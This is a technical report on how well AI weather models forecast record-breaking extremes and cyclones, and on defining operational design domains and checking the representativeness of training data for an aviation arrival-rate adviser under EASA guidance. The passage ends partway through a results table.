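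Three deterministic AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, mostly had smaller errors than HRES over the whole year. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). In forecasts two days ahead, the AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event beat the old record, as if the models had difficulty forecasting values far beyond that record. The HRES error hardly changed with the margin for cold, and HRES only mildly underestimated large heat and wind records. The AI models also predicted too few records and tended to go wrong on the same ones as each other.

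Because of the selection effect described earlier, the straight line alone is weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this effect by selecting cases in which the forecasts, rather than the outcomes, exceeded the record, and HRES still performed better. They also found the widest gap a day or two ahead, when possible futures have hardly diverged and averaging over them should matter least, so averaging is probably not the whole explanation.

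Some of the rest comes from the data that researchers use as the truth. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of scoring the ERA5-trained models against ERA5, and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis (the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts). Van Velthoven and colleagues scored all the models against each dataset in turn. In two-day forecasts of heat and cold records, all three AI models beat HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES beat all three when scored against the operational analysis. On wind records, HRES had the smaller error with either dataset.

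The forecasts may also contain more information than their underestimated peaks suggest. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) compares the same three AI models with HRES after recalibrating all their forecasts in the same way. GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, and the ranking stayed much the same at thresholds high enough to count as records.

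Probabilistic models avoid the problem of the mean and do much better. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, their Brier scores for record heat (the mean squared error of the stated probabilities) were 24% and 21% better than that of IFS-ENS. Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every member of IFS-ENS, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction reduced the IFS-ENS share to about the same level, but the AI models still had better Brier scores.

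The AI models also had an advantage over IFS-ENS when compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but it was smaller. About 62% of the stations' heat records were hotter than every IFS-ENS forecast, compared with about 50% for the AI models. Even with the AI models, a dispatcher who planned for the hottest of 50 or 60 forecasts would have underestimated the heat in about half of the record cases.

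Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four probabilistic AI models against IFS-ENS, also for 2022, covering cold and wind as well as heat. Their score covers both the probability and the size of any excess over the old record. Two days ahead, the AI models scored 18–34% better than IFS-ENS for heat and 34–41% better for cold. For wind, three of them scored 16–19% better and the fourth, a small version of GenCast, scored 29% worse. For the most extreme winds ten days ahead, two of those three did slightly worse than IFS-ENS.

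For heat far beyond the old record, WeatherNext 2's advantage over IFS-ENS rose to 55–62%, but this is not strong evidence that it extrapolates well, because most of the advantage came from places and times where no such heat occurred. IFS-ENS had given such heat more than eight times the probability that its frequency justified. Fewer false alarms save airlines money, but they don't help when extreme heat does occur. In the 28 cases where it did, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than those of IFS-ENS. That comparison rests on very few cases, some of which probably belong to the same heatwave.

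*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 studies and concludes that physics-based models keep the advantage on record-breaking events, though it describes the evidence as narrow. Its formal review excludes preprints, so it gives little weight to the latest tests of probabilistic models. Given the temperature results from those tests, a general claim that AI cannot forecast records is hard to defend, but the case against AI is stronger for wind.

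### Cyclones in the right place with winds that are too weak

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues tested three probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025. For each storm, they turned the ensemble's predicted positions into a probability map, then measured how much probability the map gave to the path the storm took. FGN, the Google DeepMind model behind WeatherNext 2, beat IFS-ENS on about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. They excluded the other 12 because too few of the forecasts contained a storm that their software could match to the real one. Because they tested only storms that had happened, they could not count false alarms.

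FGN also located the strongest winds and lowest pressures within a storm more accurately than IFS-ENS, but it underestimated the peak winds. The average peak wind in IFS-ENS stayed within 10% of the operational analysis, while the averages in FGN and GenCast were further below it in short- and medium-range forecasts. The spread of the FGN and GenCast ensembles also did not match the actual uncertainty. The observed value was more likely to fall at some ranks among the ensemble members than at others, whereas every rank is equally likely in a well-calibrated ensemble.

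Cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the grid points in a global model, so even a large error there hardly changes the global average. On the 2021–2023 storms, GenCast was about 1% better than another AI model, FourCastNet 3, over the whole globe, but 3–5% better around cyclones. However, GenCast had the larger error in peak wind at short and medium range. Even the average around cyclones didn't show this, because a storm covers many grid points and its peak only a few.

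*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather forecast the paths of tropical cyclones in 2020–2024 better than physics-based models overall, but worse for the few that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Large-scale winds make most paths predictable, and sudden turns are rare exceptions.

### Extremes that the reference data make too weak

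A model trained on ERA5 would predict cyclone winds that are too weak even if it reproduced ERA5 perfectly, because ERA5 itself underestimates them. The physics-based model behind ERA5 has a grid spacing of about 31 km and can represent smaller features only as averages. Suppose a squall 5 km wide, with winds of 40 knots, stretches across a grid cell in which the wind is otherwise 10 knots. These are invented figures, but the average they give is instructive:

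(5 × 40 + 26 × 10) / 31 ≈ 15 knots

A pilot landing in a squall might face a 40-knot wind that the training data record as closer to 15 knots. Rainfall in ERA5 has similar problems because it makes no direct use of the observations that would improve it most. Zhang and colleagues left rain out of their comparison partly because ERA5's rainfall has regional biases.

Testing against ERA5 hides the error, since the forecast and the reference are both too low. Messori and colleagues note that the assessment of a model's cyclone strength can reverse when testers switch from ERA5 to the official records of past storms. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Because the two data sets disagree this much about which records occurred, a test against only one of them can't show which model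 predicts records better.

Developers try to reduce the bias by giving ERA5-trained models further training on the sharper operational analysis. FGN and the 2025 version of GenCast were both trained this way, yet Chalumeau and colleagues found that their storms were still too weak, with strengths closer to those in ERA5 than to those in the operational analysis. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the early training has a lasting effect. In both models, stronger winds went with lower pressures almost as consistently as in the operational analysis, with rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84 compared with −0.88.

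Training on better data seems to help a lot. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which Google DeepMind trained on global analyses and a database of observed cyclones. For the cyclones of 2023–2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size were on average as good as those that leading operational models made a day or more later. Its inputs were far coarser than those of regional physics-based models, so a coarse grid does not by itself prevent good forecasts of strength. The weak winds that other AI models predict may therefore be due more to their training data than to any limit on what such models can learn.

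*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that adding predictions from DeepMind's model to a weighted average of several forecasts improved that average substantially. The model can also produce ensembles of up to 1,000 members, which capture rare events better than the usual 50. These results don't contradict the deletion experiment, because DeepMind trained its model on a database of past cyclones, the kind of data Sun and colleagues removed from FourCastNet's training data.

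### What this means for wind, ice and visibility limits

In these experiments, AI weather models fail most clearly at predicting the strength of an event, especially peak wind and heavy rain. These failures are worst in deterministic models and in events with no comparably strong example anywhere in the training data. The models predict cyclone paths and record temperatures much more reliably, particularly if they are probabilistic. The experiments therefore don't show that AI models fail on extremes in general, or that they generally outperform physics-based models. A model may still predict an unprecedented event at one airport well if its training data includes similar storms elsewhere.

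Aviation rules depend on the quantities that AI weather models predict least well. Suppose an airport has a crosswind limit of 35 knots and its forecasting model makes strong winds 10% too weak. The model would forecast a 38-knot crosswind as about 34 knots, just inside the limit. That 4-knot error would reverse the decision, even though it would barely show in an average over the year.

If the shortfall were always 10%, the airport could correct for it by treating a forecast of 31.5 knots as the limit. The correction is harder if the shortfall grows with wind strength, as Zhang and colleagues found for records. It is impossible if the forecasts stop rising, because winds of 38 and 50 knots would then produce the same forecast. The pressure forecasts in the deletion experiment nearly did this. The recalibration results suggest that existing models' forecasts usually keep rising enough to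 be corrected, but the airport would need more past cases of strong wind than it has to work out the correction.

Several of the studies that Messori and colleagues review come close to aviation's own hazards:

| Hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| Strong wind over Norway | An AI model called Bris beat ECMWF's global model but not the regional physics-based model for the strongest winds |
| Wind at Californian stations | AI models did about as well as global physics-based models and clearly worse than a regional one |
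| Jets of fast air at low level over the South China Sea | Pangu-Weather had a smaller average wind error than ECMWF's model but made the jets too weak and too small |
| Freezing rain and other winter precipitation in China | AI methods consistently improved on physics-based models in predicting the type of precipitation |
| Conditions that favour thunderstorms | GraphCast and Pangu-Weather matched or beat HRES on average error but did not consistently beat it on a score that allows for small errors in position |

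The freezing-rain result is encouraging, because a forecast of the precipitation type is close to what a winter operation needs. But the training data contained those kinds of weather, so the result doesn't show how well a model would forecast an ice storm worse than any on record. The thunderstorm result is about two ingredients of storms, unstable air and changes of wind with height, and a good forecast of those doesn't show whether a storm will form over the airport or 30 km away. Regional physics-based models did better on the strongest winds, which suggests that an airport with access to one should keep it for crosswind decisions even if an AI model has the better average score.

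This evidence is less informative about forecasts of visibility, turbulence and ice on the aircraft, because the experiments on unseen extremes score temperature, wind, rain, pressure and the position of storms. Estimating visibility in metres from these variables requires another model, which has its own errors. Fog often depends on small differences in temperature and humidity near the ground, and a fog bank over one runway can be much smaller than a 31 km grid cell. An AI model's success with record heat is therefore weak evidence that it can forecast fog.

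A planner also cannot safely use an AI weather model to estimate how often a rare condition occurs. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (2025), Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues trained an AI model on 100 years of simulated weather and ran it many times to see how often it produced heatwaves. Its frequency estimates were wrong even for heatwaves that occur about once a decade, although its forecasts of individual heatwaves were useful.

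Which model is better also depends on how much it costs to protect against an extreme compared with the loss that protection would prevent. One of the studies in Messori and colleagues' review compared the economic value of ECMWF's AI and physics-based forecasts of extreme temperature and wind. The physics-based model, HRES, correctly predicted more of the extremes, which made it more valuable where protection was cheap compared with the loss. The AI model, AIFS, gave fewer false alarms and was more valuable where protection was expensive. Loading extra fuel for a possible diversion is usually cheap compared with the potential loss, while cancelling a morning's flights may be expensive, so an airline could reasonably use different forecasts for the two decisions.

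## Defining the operating conditions and what must be shown about them

Developers have to define the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a tool is meant to operate, before they can tell what their data lack. For example, an archive with no freezing rain is good enough for a tool that nobody will use in freezing rain. The European regulator also refers to the ODD in much of what it expects developers to show about their data and models.

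### From the task to a list of parameters

The work starts with a concept of operations, a plain description of who uses the tool, what they use it for, and what they do without it. The arrival-rate adviser at the invented airport serves a traffic manager, who decides each hour how many landings to accept in each of the next six hours. The adviser doesn't choose runways or space aircraft. If it is unavailable, the manager uses a printed table of standard rates. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends writing out scenarios that any user can follow, including some in which the tool is outside its intended conditions.

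The developers then go through the scenarios and list everything that could change the right answer. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts such parameters into environmental (weather, dust, light), operational (such as altitude and speed) and system health. Developers can easily forget system health, which for the adviser includes whether the landing aids work and how old the latest forecast is. The list also needs time and place, because the same visibility reading has different implications on a January morning and a July afternoon.

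EASA's concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, 2024) separates the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of the machine-learning component inside it. The ODD is often narrower. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a component for take-offs at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There are too few records of take-offs below sea level, so they start the model's ODD at sea level, and another part of the system has to handle the lower airports.

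Developers can justifiably narrow the ODD when data are thin, but they can take it too far. The worked example by Werner and colleagues, a collision-avoidance system, excludes all adverse weather in a single line. That is reasonable for demonstrating a method, but in the arrival-rate adviser the same exclusion would remove the hours when the manager most needs help, while making the data look complete. It would make even less sense for SMART, which the FAA planned to use first for rescheduling flights cancelled by bad weather. A reviewer should therefore read the exclusions before the coverage figures.

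### Ranges, distributions and dependencies

Each parameter needs a range. Specifications are a natural source, but the ranges they give can be narrower than those seen in real operations. In the take-off example, the specified speed limit is Mach 0.4, and Kaakai and colleagues point out that heavy cargo aircraft often exceed it. Either the design excludes those aircraft or the range has to go up to about Mach 0.5.

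A parameter also needs a distribution, because a test score depends on the mix of cases. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and one who uses the opposite mix measures 86%. Both calculations are correct, and the results differ because the testers had no agreed mix. Two testers of the adviser could likewise report different scores because they included different amounts of fog.

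The distribution of operating conditions in the ODD should come from a source other than the training data. Four episodes of freezing rain in five years are weak evidence of its long-run frequency, and a 30-year log from the airport's weather station would be a better guide. If the developers copy the shares from the training record, the record will match the ODD by construction and the comparison will be useless. Werner and colleagues leave most distributions blank until they have data, which makes this mistake more likely.

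Listing a separate range for each parameter can allow combinations that are impossible. A temperature range up to 40 °C and a precipitation list that includes snow together allow snow at 40 °C. Other combinations are possible but absent from the data, like the wind and humidity of the Dubai storm. Developers therefore need to record which parameters depend on which. Under EASA's concept paper, the range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their table format cannot record such dependencies, or anything that depends on the order of events, such as rain followed by frost.

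The last step is to mark the edge and corner cases. Kaakai and colleagues divide corner cases into feasible and infeasible ones. A take-off from 15,000 feet is infeasible because no runway is that high. Developers should give a reason for each corner they rule out and have a meteorologist check it. A developer who forgot about blowing snow might wrongly rule out 100 metres of visibility in a 35-knot crosswind.

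### An ODD for the arrival-rate adviser

The table is a short ODD for the invented airport. All its figures are invented, and it reuses any shares of hours given in earlier tables.

| Parameter | Range | Expected share of hours | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 100 m and above | Below 1,000 m: 0.5% | Weather regime, time of day |
| Crosswind | 0 to 35 knots | Above 25 knots: 1% | Weather regime |
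| Temperature | −15 to 40 °C | Below 0 °C: 4% | Month, time of day |
| Precipitation | None, rain, snow, freezing rain | Snow: 0.5%; freezing rain: 0.05% | Temperature |
| Weather regime | Settled, fronts, thunderstorms, overnight fog, sea fog, snow and ice | 80%, 17%, 2%, 0.35%, 0.05%, 0.6% | Month, time of day |
| Open runways | 1 or 2 | One closed: 3% | Snow clearance, planned repairs |
| Landing aids | Working or failed | Failed: 0.1% | Maintenance schedule |
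| Scheduled arrivals | 0 to 44 an hour | From the timetable | Time of day, month |
| Age of forecast | 0 to 6 hours | Over 3 hours: 2% | Health of the data feed |

The ODD excludes visibility below 100 metres, volcanic ash and the closure of both runways. In these conditions the adviser gives no recommendation and the manager uses the printed table.

This set of parameters has a serious gap because it omits the condition of the runway surface. Suppose freezing rain stops at six in the morning. By eight the sky is clear, visibility is 10 km, the crosswind is 5 knots, the temperature is −2 °C and both runways are open. Every listed parameter has an ordinary value, so the adviser recommends the usual 40 landings an hour. But the runways are still icy, and the controllers would accept only 20.

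The training record won't correct the mistake. Of its roughly 1,500 dry hours below freezing, suppose 32 followed an ice storm and had 20 landings, while the rest had 40. The average is

(1,468 × 40 + 32 × 20) / 1,500 ≈ 39.6

A model trained to minimise squared error would predict about that value for all 1,500 hours, including the icy ones, and would be nearly right 98% of the time.

Kaakai and colleagues call such inputs novelties. They lie inside the ODD as written, but would lie outside it if the developers had included another parameter. In their example, a flight envelope lists only altitude and airspeed, not air temperature, so the model gives a response suited to a different speed. They warn that a monitor may not catch novelties in operation, since developers who could detect the condition would have put it in the ODD.

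Developers have a better chance of finding the gap beforehand. They can look for hours in which controllers accepted far fewer landings than expected from the listed parameters, and ask the controllers why. The 32 icy hours would stand out because the landing rate was half the normal rate. Airports already report the state of their runways on a scale from 0 to 6, so the missing data on runway condition probably exist. But this search can only find conditions that occurred during the recorded period.

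### Deriving an ODD from experts, records or a probability model

The table above came from expert analysis, the traditional approach in aviation. The quality of such an analysis depends on who does it. Werner and colleagues compare their ODD for horizontal collision avoidance with one from the earlier MLEAP project, which listed six parameters. Theirs lists well over twice as many. The additions include how fast the pilot's own aircraft can turn, which affects the best advice, and the type of aircraft, without which developers might train on helicopter data by mistake. But they set the pilot's reaction time and the satellite positioning error to zero, and both are sometimes larger in practice.

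In their format, readers should assume that any attribute the ODD doesn't list has no effect on the system. An attribute that experts considered and rejected therefore looks the same as one that nobody thought of. Werner and colleagues say developers must validate these assumptions, but developers can't easily validate an assumption they don't know they made. A list of rejected parameters, with reasons, would at least let reviewers challenge those exclusions.

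The opposite approach is to derive the ODD from the records. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, give every recorded condition a zone of influence, αᵢ, which is 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine the zones into a single score for any condition x:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x))

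Two nearby records that each contribute 0.5 give a score of 0.75. A condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The researchers choose this threshold so that only a small share of held-back records, such as 10%, should fall outside the ODD.

This method follows the shape of the data closely, so it can pick up dependencies that no expert wrote down. When the researchers removed a whole region from the data for vertical collision avoidance, the method wrongly included 4% of test points from the gap. The simplest alternative, a convex hull stretched around the remaining points, included 55%.

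It does much worse at finding valid conditions that are missing from the records. The researchers tested it on two collision-avoidance systems whose true ODDs they knew. Over 99% of the points it placed inside an ODD did belong there, but with the 10% setting it found only 59% of the test points within one ODD and 46% of those within the other. The recorded flights did not cover large parts of either ODD. The researchers also warn that unsafe conditions stay in the ODD if they appear in the records, because the method identifies where data are dense, whether or not operation there is safe.

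A more basic problem with using this approach to judge training data is that the records will almost perfectly cover an ODD derived from them. For example, if a five-year archive had no hour with both freezing rain and a closed runway, the ODD would omit that combination and a coverage check would not reveal the gap. The method is more useful for checking an ODD that experts wrote independently.

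Wiesbrock takes a third approach, combining structure defined by experts with statistics. It starts with an ontology, a formal list of the things that can occur, their properties and their relations. The worked example is for automatic trains, but its weather part would suit an airport. The modeller divides each property into classes, such as clear or foggy, uses meteorological tables to find how often each class occurs, and states the dependencies. An algorithm then calculates probabilities for the combinations of classes that are consistent with these frequencies and dependencies.

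Suppose it snows in 3% of hours at some airport and 40% of hours are warm. If snow and warmth were independent, 1.2% of hours would have warm snow. The modeller forbids this combination. All the snow must then fall in the other 60% of hours, where its share rises to

0.03 / 0.6 = 5%

The overall shares of snow and warmth stay the same. Developers can therefore describe a large domain without estimating the frequency of every combination, which would be infeasible for nine parameters.

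However, the probabilities of all the classes add up to 100%, so a condition outside the ontology gets a probability of zero. Testers who draw their cases from the model will never draw an icy runway under a clear sky unless the modeller included that combination. Omitting a dependency also causes errors. If nobody links low visibility to runway closures, the model treats them as independent and predicts that they will coincide for seven hours in five years, whatever the true figure is.

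It therefore makes sense to write the ODD with experts first and then compare it with the records. Records outside the experts' ranges may mean that a range is too narrow, as with the cargo aircraft. Regions of the ODD without records either describe impossible conditions or are gaps in the data, and an expert has to decide which. The comparison can't reveal a parameter missing from both the experts' list and the archive. To find such a parameter, the developers need people and documents from outside the project, such as snow crews, incident reports and controllers from airports with a different climate.

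### Single variables and weather regimes

The adviser's ODD describes the weather by measured variables and by regimes. Variables are easier to check, because anyone can see whether an instrument's reading is in range. But regimes distinguish fog from a thunderstorm, which a visibility reading alone can't do.

Wiesbrock's weather model shows the limits of treating variables separately. It began with rainfall, visibility, wind and the position of the sun. However, fog and the sun's height both depend on the time of day, and snow and the sun's height both depend on the season. Wiesbrock added season, time of day and temperature to account for these links. A regime accounts for similar links with a single label.

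Wiesbrock also recommends dividing conditions until the system's failure rate is about the same throughout each class. By this rule, "fog" is too broad, since an adviser may handle overnight fog well and sea fog badly. Settled weather could stay a single class even though it covers 80% of the hours. Developers rarely know the failure rates in advance, so they will have to revise the classes after the first tests.

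To find regimes in an archive, analysts often use clustering. They describe each hour by a row of numbers, such as wind, gusts, temperature, humidity, pressure and visibility, along with how much each has changed in the past three hours. They divide each variable by its standard deviation so that the choice of units doesn't matter. A common algorithm, k-means, then sorts the rows into k groups, making this sum as small as it can:

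S = Σ ‖xᵢ − μ(xᵢ)‖²

Here xᵢ is one row and μ(xᵢ) is the average of its group. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres and assigns each row to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its rows and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The result depends on k and on the starting centres, so analysts try several of each, keep the groups that recur and ask a meteorologist to identify them.

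Unfortunately, k-means tends to miss rare regimes. Separating n rows from a much larger group reduces S by about n × d², where d is the distance between the two centres. Suppose the 22 hours of freezing rain lie six standard deviations from everything else. Giving them their own group reduces S by

22 × 6² = 792

Splitting 20,000 hours of settled weather into two halves whose centres are one standard deviation apart reduces the total squared distance to the cluster centres by 5,000. The algorithm will therefore tend to divide the settled weather several times before it isolates the hours with ice. Developers can avoid this by clustering only the hours with disruption, or by using a fixed rule to identify known hazards such as freezing rain and clustering the rest. They should also count separate weather episodes as well as hours, because a cluster of 22 similar hours may come from a single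 storm.

Regimes have vague boundaries, since a thunderstorm can leave fog behind it. A label such as "overnight fog" is also broad, covering visibility of both 150 and 900 metres, and clustering can't identify a regime that isn't in the archive. The adviser's ODD therefore keeps the measured variables and adds the regime as another parameter. Checks on pairs of parameters will then include thunderstorms with one runway closed.

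### What EASA expects developers to show

EASA's Issue 02 covers tools that assist a person (Level 1) and tools that work with a person as a team (Level 2). The arrival-rate adviser would be Level 1. EASA usually accompanies each objective with "anticipated means of compliance", which are examples of how a developer might meet it. These examples contain much of the detail about rare conditions.

| Objective | What the developer should do | EASA's examples of how |
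|---|---|---|
| DM-07 | Verify throughout the project that the data meet the requirements set for them | Cut each parameter's range into intervals and count the records in each combination; compare distributions with statistical tests |
| DM-08 | Confirm that the ODD and the data sets are appropriate | Check that the test data cover the whole ODD, with the necessary completeness and representativeness |
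| LM-16 | Confirm that the checks on the trained model are complete | Evaluate performance over all pairs of ODD parameters |
| IMP-10 | Verify that the model is robust in adverse conditions once it is in the form that will run in service | Test edge or corner cases, such as snow and fog for image-based systems, and inputs outside the ODD |

Other objectives support these. Under DA-04, developers state their requirements for completeness and representativeness along with their other data requirements. In the example for DA-07, experts review the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies. The text of LM-12 itself requires developers to verify that the model stays stable across the whole ODD when there are small disturbances in the input, such as sensor noise.

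The pairs in LM-16 are a sensible minimum. The adviser's nine parameters form 36 pairs, which is manageable, and one of them is low visibility with a closed runway. But a developer could cover every pair without testing a combination of three conditions, such as a wet runway, a strong crosswind and a closed second runway. EASA also doesn't specify how finely to divide each parameter's range, so a developer who divides visibility only at 5 km could cover every pair without testing dense fog.

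EASA's snow and fog example also needs to be adapted for the adviser. Snow degrades a camera's image, so it makes sense to test a camera's robustness in snow. The adviser receives visibility as a number, and 300 metres is no harder to process than 10 km. Its adverse conditions also include a late forecast, a frozen sensor and conflicting readings from two instruments. Developers who followed EASA's example literally would test fog but might miss these other conditions.

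EASA's guidance covers models that stay fixed after approval, and EASA states that for now it will not accept models that keep learning in service. Developers who want to use data from each new ice storm therefore have to retrain the adviser and show that the new version also meets the objectives.

### The state of the rules in late 2026

Issue 02 is guidance, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed. Developers can use it to prepare for an approval, and EASA can refer to it in individual projects. On 10 November 2025 EASA proposed formal rules in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to EASA's summary, the specifications respond to the requirements of the EU's AI Act and should eventually allow AI in other areas of aviation. EASA planned a second proposal, but it wasn't on the list of recent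 work that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September.

EASA published proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and to symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules (EASA, 2026). It also adds Level 3, advanced automation that may run with no person present. These additions matter little for a tool like the adviser, which learns from labelled records and leaves the decision to a manager. Its developers should still check the wording of each objective in the new issue before building their evidence around the old one.

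Industry is writing its own standard through a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that set aviation standards. The standard, ARP6983/ED-324, will set out a process for developing and approving aviation products that contain AI. The categories that Kaakai and colleagues define, including novelties and infeasible corner cases, came out of the committee's work and will serve as reference terms in the standard. In February 2026 Werner and colleagues expected it to be published within the year.

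The US FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles such as introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and relying on industry standards. It distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning, but has no list of data objectives comparable to EASA's. For SMART, the FAA is the buyer and operator as well as the safety regulator. Publishing an ODD with ranges for weather, staffing and data outages would partly answer the questions members of Congress asked about severe weather.

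The US Transportation Secretary defended SMART by stressing that controllers stay in charge, whereas EASA warned in its September paper that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has a clear and workable role. A manager who has seen only two ice storms in five years may have little basis for overruling the adviser in a third.

### Whether the guidance should set numbers

None of the objectives in the table contains a number. EASA doesn't say how many hours of freezing rain are enough or how far a distribution may deviate from the ODD. It leaves developers to define and document acceptable levels of model performance, which it says generally depend on the use. Drawing on the MLEAP project, it says completeness has to be assessed case by case, using several methods and considerable expert judgement.

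Bad advice from an arrival-rate adviser usually causes delay, while bad advice from a collision-avoidance system can kill people, so one fixed count for both would be too strict for the first or too lax for the second. A fixed count is also easy to meet without improving the data. If the rule were 20 records for every condition, the adviser's 22 hours of freezing rain would pass, although they come from only four episodes. Developers could also meet almost any count by using wider intervals.

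If the guidance sets no numbers, developers choose the parameters, the intervals and the pass mark, and then report that they have passed. One company could judge an archive sufficient and another could judge the same archive insufficient, and both would be following the guidance. An authority with few machine-learning specialists would find it hard to reject a figure as too low, because it would have no reference value for comparison. A developer who already knows what the archive contains will be tempted to set a pass mark that the archive meets.

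EASA's objectives partly guard against this last problem because they make data requirements and acceptable performance levels part of planning. EASA could go further without setting a universal figure. It could require developers to register their intervals and minimum numbers of independent episodes before they examine the archive, and publish worked examples for a few common tools. The adviser's developers would then have to justify a minimum of, say, ten ice storms before they found out that they had only four.

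## Checking that the data match the expected mix of conditions

Once the ODD gives the expected share of hours for each condition, developers can check whether their data have the same mix. EASA considers data representative if the sampling was independent and "according to the right distribution". To test this, developers choose a target distribution for each parameter and measure how much the data differ from it. EASA advises them to set their requirements before choosing a statistical technique. Otherwise they may choose whichever technique makes the data look good.

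### Choosing a target distribution

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, 2026) ranks the sources developers can use to set a target for each parameter. Representative records from real operations come first, followed by reference simulations, then an assumption based on physics, then expert judgement or an industry standard. If none of these is available, developers mark the parameter as undefined and investigate further. They also record the source and reasons for each target so that a reviewer can challenge it.

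The time left until two aircraft reach their closest approach is a good example of a target based on physics. When the aircraft approach each other at steady speeds, this time falls by one second every second. A recorder that samples at a fixed rate will therefore collect about as many rows with 50 seconds left as with 5, so the target distribution is uniform.

At the invented airport, the best source of records depends on the parameter. The weather station's 30-year log is a good source for thunderstorms and fog, but next season's timetable is a better guide to scheduled arrivals than the past five years. Reanalysis would be a poor source for crosswinds because ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds. A target based on it would include too few hours above 25 knots, and a data set with the same shortage would pass the check.

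### Measuring the difference

Suppose a data set has n records and the developers have cut a parameter's range into k bins. The target puts a share pᵢ of the records in bin i, so the expected number there is npᵢ. The number they find is Oᵢ. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected number:

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − npᵢ)² / (npᵢ)

If the records are independent draws from the target, χ² will usually be near k − 1, the number of degrees of freedom. The test rejects the match if χ² is above a limit that it would exceed by chance only 5% of the time. With two bins, the limit is 3.84. The test is reliable only if every bin has an expected count of about five or more. One year of test data would be too little for freezing rain, which should occur in 4.4 of the 8,760 hours.

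The test result depends heavily on the number of records. Thunderstorms should fill 2% of hours at the invented airport, or 6 hours out of 300. A set of 300 hours with only 2 thunderstorm hours passes the test (χ² ≈ 2.7), although two thirds of the expected thunderstorm hours are missing. The full five-year record should contain 876 thunderstorm hours, and a count of 818 fails the test, although the shortfall is less than 7%.

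That rejection would be too strict, because the test treats each hour as independent. If the 876 hours came from 250 storms lasting about 3.5 hours each, the total would typically vary by about 55 hours by chance, so a shortfall of 58 hours would not be unusual.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares shares instead of counts, so it does not grow with the size of the data set. If qᵢ = Oᵢ/n is the share of records found in bin i, and ln is the natural logarithm, then

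D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

D is zero if every share matches the target and positive otherwise. If a bin is empty but its target share is above zero, D becomes infinite. Stefani and colleagues avoid this by giving each empty bin a share of one in a million and rescaling all the shares so that they add up to 1.

Cramér's V starts from chi-squared and removes the effect of the number of records:

V = √(χ²/n) = √(Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ)

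V is also zero for a perfect match. It usually ranges from 0 to 1, but here it can be larger, up to √(k − 1) for k equally likely bins.

EASA sets no pass marks for D or V, so Stefani and colleagues propose these:

| Rating | D | V | What it means for the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 | Strong evidence of representativeness |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 | Generally acceptable if the developer gives reasons |
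| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 | Collect more data where they are short |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 | Weakens the case for the data |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more | The claim of representativeness is at risk |

A parameter passes if every bin contains at least one record and both measures are within a chosen tolerance, such as "good" or better. The limits for V are adapted from conventions for behavioural research, and the researchers acknowledge they have not yet tied the limits to how much each parameter matters for safety.

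### Results from simulated collisions

Stefani and colleagues tried the method on existing simulations of near-collisions between aircraft, in which one neural network issues commands to climb or descend and another issues commands to turn. The researchers set the targets using expert judgement and engineering assumptions. The simulations had produced 1.97 million rows of data for a different purpose, so a poor match with the targets does not mean the networks are flawed.

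| Network | Parameter | Bins filled | D | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb or descend | Relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.168 (good) |
| Climb or descend | Own climb rate | 64.35% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.236 (moderate) |
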